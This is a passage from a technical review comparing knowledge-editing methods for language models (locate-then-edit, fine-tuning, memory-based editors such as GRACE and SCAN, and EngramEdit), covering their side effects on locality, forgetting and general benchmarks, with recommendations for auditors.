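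Fine-tuning on a stream of updates also makes a model forget some of the earlier ones, which locality tests don't measure. In MedKIT, replay reduced this forgetting but did not prevent it. SEEKR improved answers about new updates by 51 points on average, but answers about earlier updates by only 30. For LoRA-Merge, the gains were 39 and 16 points.

### Wrong lookups in memory-based editors

Leaving the original weights intact doesn't guarantee unchanged answers, because a memory-based editor must decide which questions need a stored edit. GRACE and MELO do this by measuring the distance between the model's internal state for the new question and the state stored with each edit. In this invented example, the store holds the Louvre edit and applies it to any question within a chosen radius:

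| Question | Distance | Radius 1 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Louvre? | 0 | edit used | edit used |
| In which city does the Louvre stand? | 4 | missed | edit used |
| Who designed the Louvre Pyramid? | 3 | ignored | wrongly used |
| Where is the Prado? | 6 | ignored | ignored |

With the wider radius, the model might answer "Rome" when asked about the architect. No radius yields correct answers to all four, because the question about the architect is closer to the stored edit than the paraphrase is.

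The SCAN comparison shows both kinds of error on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, GRACE had 99.8% locality but only 1.0% paraphrase success. MELO reached 59.7% on paraphrases, but its locality was 48.1%. Wrong lookups may explain that low locality, since MELO's locality was 88.6% on zsRE, whose unrelated questions resemble the edits less. Liu and colleagues did not count MELO's wrong lookups, however, so other faults may have contributed.

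SCAN uses an added network to describe the model's internal state as a small set of active features, and applies a stored edit when the question's features overlap enough with the edit's. In a test on CounterFact, this rule correctly rejected 93.1% of neighbourhood prompts on Qwen3-8B and 92.1% on Gemma-2-2B. SCAN's locality scores after 1,000 edits were almost the same, at 93.0% and 92.0%, which suggests that most of its remaining errors come from applying edits to the wrong prompts.

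A larger store of edits can cause more wrong lookups. If each stored edit had an independent 0.01% chance of matching an unrelated question, 63% of unrelated questions would match at least one edit in a store of 10,000. Real matches are not independent, but the calculation shows why a test with 100 stored edits is a poor guide to how a store of 10,000 will behave. The auditor should log which edit the system retrieves for every test question, then report missed edits and wrong lookups separately.

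Memory-based editors can lose earlier edits too. In MedKIT, MEMOIR gained 47 points on new updates but only 17 on earlier ones. Thede and colleagues attribute this difference to interference within the memory. GRACE kept its earlier updates, but they barely helped with reworded questions.

Some editors also slow the model down. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE took roughly 100 to 500 seconds per test case of several questions, because the fast inference software did not support their added components. Methods that worked with the software took about 2 to 10 seconds. Better software could narrow this gap, but WISE also needed more than 100 seconds to write each update.

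### Editing a model's built-in memory

EngramEdit uses a memory that some newer models already contain. At each position in a text, such a model looks up learned vectors for the last few tokens, called n-grams, and adds information from them to its computation. LongCat-Flash-Lite uses n-grams of two, three and four tokens. EngramEdit changes what these lookups return while leaving the rest of the model fixed:

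1. The model writes four rewordings of the fact.
2. An optimiser finds a change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer for all the wordings.
3. The editor works out how to divide that change among the n-grams at the end of the subject's name.

For the third step, it chooses the changes U that minimise

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Here, A records which wording uses which n-gram, B contains the required changes in the memory's output, and uⱼ is the change to n-gram j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common n-grams, which are more likely to occur in unrelated questions. For example, the editor would change an n-gram found only in one museum's name more freely than a common two-token phrase.

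After 2,000 CounterFact edits, EngramEdit had 99.5% edit success, 97.0% paraphrase success and 85.2% locality, compared with 86.8% locality before editing. Fine-tuning only the n-grams at the end of each subject's name gave the same locality without the special penalty, so restricting the edit to a few n-grams probably provides much of the protection.

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its mean F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, on six general tasks. Most scores changed little, but the score fell more on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that an edit may alter one sentence's representation more than the other's because the two can use different n-grams. Each task had only 100 questions, so if 10% of the results on a task changed, the confidence interval around the change in its score would extend about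 6 points either way.

Editing damaged unrelated facts more on zsRE. After 2,000 edits with EngramEdit, the model wrongly answered about 13% of the unrelated questions it had originally got right. With MoEEdit it was about 6%, although those edits were also less successful. More than 92% of EngramEdit's new errors involved a changed n-gram. A high figure was almost inevitable, because an edit has no effect unless one of its n-grams appears in the text, but it confirms that unrelated questions trigger the edits.

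The store of changes grows with the number of distinct n-grams edited. The method also needs a model with this kind of memory, and the experiments tested only one such model. The experiments excluded AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for models without separate expert sub-networks, so they don't show which method is safer.

### Side effects by family

The table combines results from different models and years, so its entries describe typical findings and do not rank the families. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here measured that effect after ordinary factual edits.

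| Side effect | Locate-then-edit | Meta-learned (MEND) | Fine-tuning (capped or LoRA) | Memory-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Small loss at first, often large in sequences | Slight to severe, depending on the study | Small in some tests, severe on one MedKIT model | Small with narrow lookups, large with broad ones |
| Generated text | Decline or collapse in long sequences | Collapse in one sequential study | Collapse in one sequential study with a cap | Little change in MedKIT's open answers |
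| General benchmarks | Stable, then collapse; limit varies by model | Conflicting results | Small losses with good settings | Small to moderate losses in MedKIT |
| Use of evidence about unedited facts | Worse with MEMIT and AlphaEdit | Untested | Worse with LoRA; untested with a cap | Untested |
| Other entities after a mention of the subject | Large errors | Severe errors on GPT-J | Smaller errors with a cap, but weaker edits | Severe errors with WISE on GPT-J |
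| Subject's other facts | Frequent changes | Frequent changes | Losses in long passages with a cap | Few with SERAC, more with IKE |
| Demographic bias | Uneven losses between groups with MEMIT | Uneven losses between groups | Uneven losses with a cap; untested with LoRA | Untested |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

For one urgent correction, a corrected version of ROME or a single MEMIT edit is a reasonable first choice. Either takes seconds, usually works for paraphrases, and avoids accumulated damage if the auditor starts from the original weights. Other facts about the same subject need the closest checking. If too many of them change, a memory-based editor with a tested lookup is better, provided the serving software supports it.

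For a batch of updates, a suitable method is fine-tuning with repeated passes over all the facts, preferably with penalties for changing unrelated answers. The auditor should compare it with MEMIT, applied in a single batch, at equal success on paraphrased prompts. Fine-tuning has the stronger recent results on large sets of edits, but the choice should also depend on how well each edited model uses documents.

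No editor in MedKIT combined strong edits with stable retention over a stream of updates. One practical approach is to keep every update in a list, put recent ones in a memory-based editor, and periodically retrain a fresh copy of the original model on the whole list. Starting from a fresh copy prevents damage from carrying over between rounds, and moving facts out of the memory keeps it small. This combination still needs a direct test. Supplying documents through retrieval avoids weight changes, but in MedKIT the keyword search found the right document among its top three results for only 40% of the basic questions.
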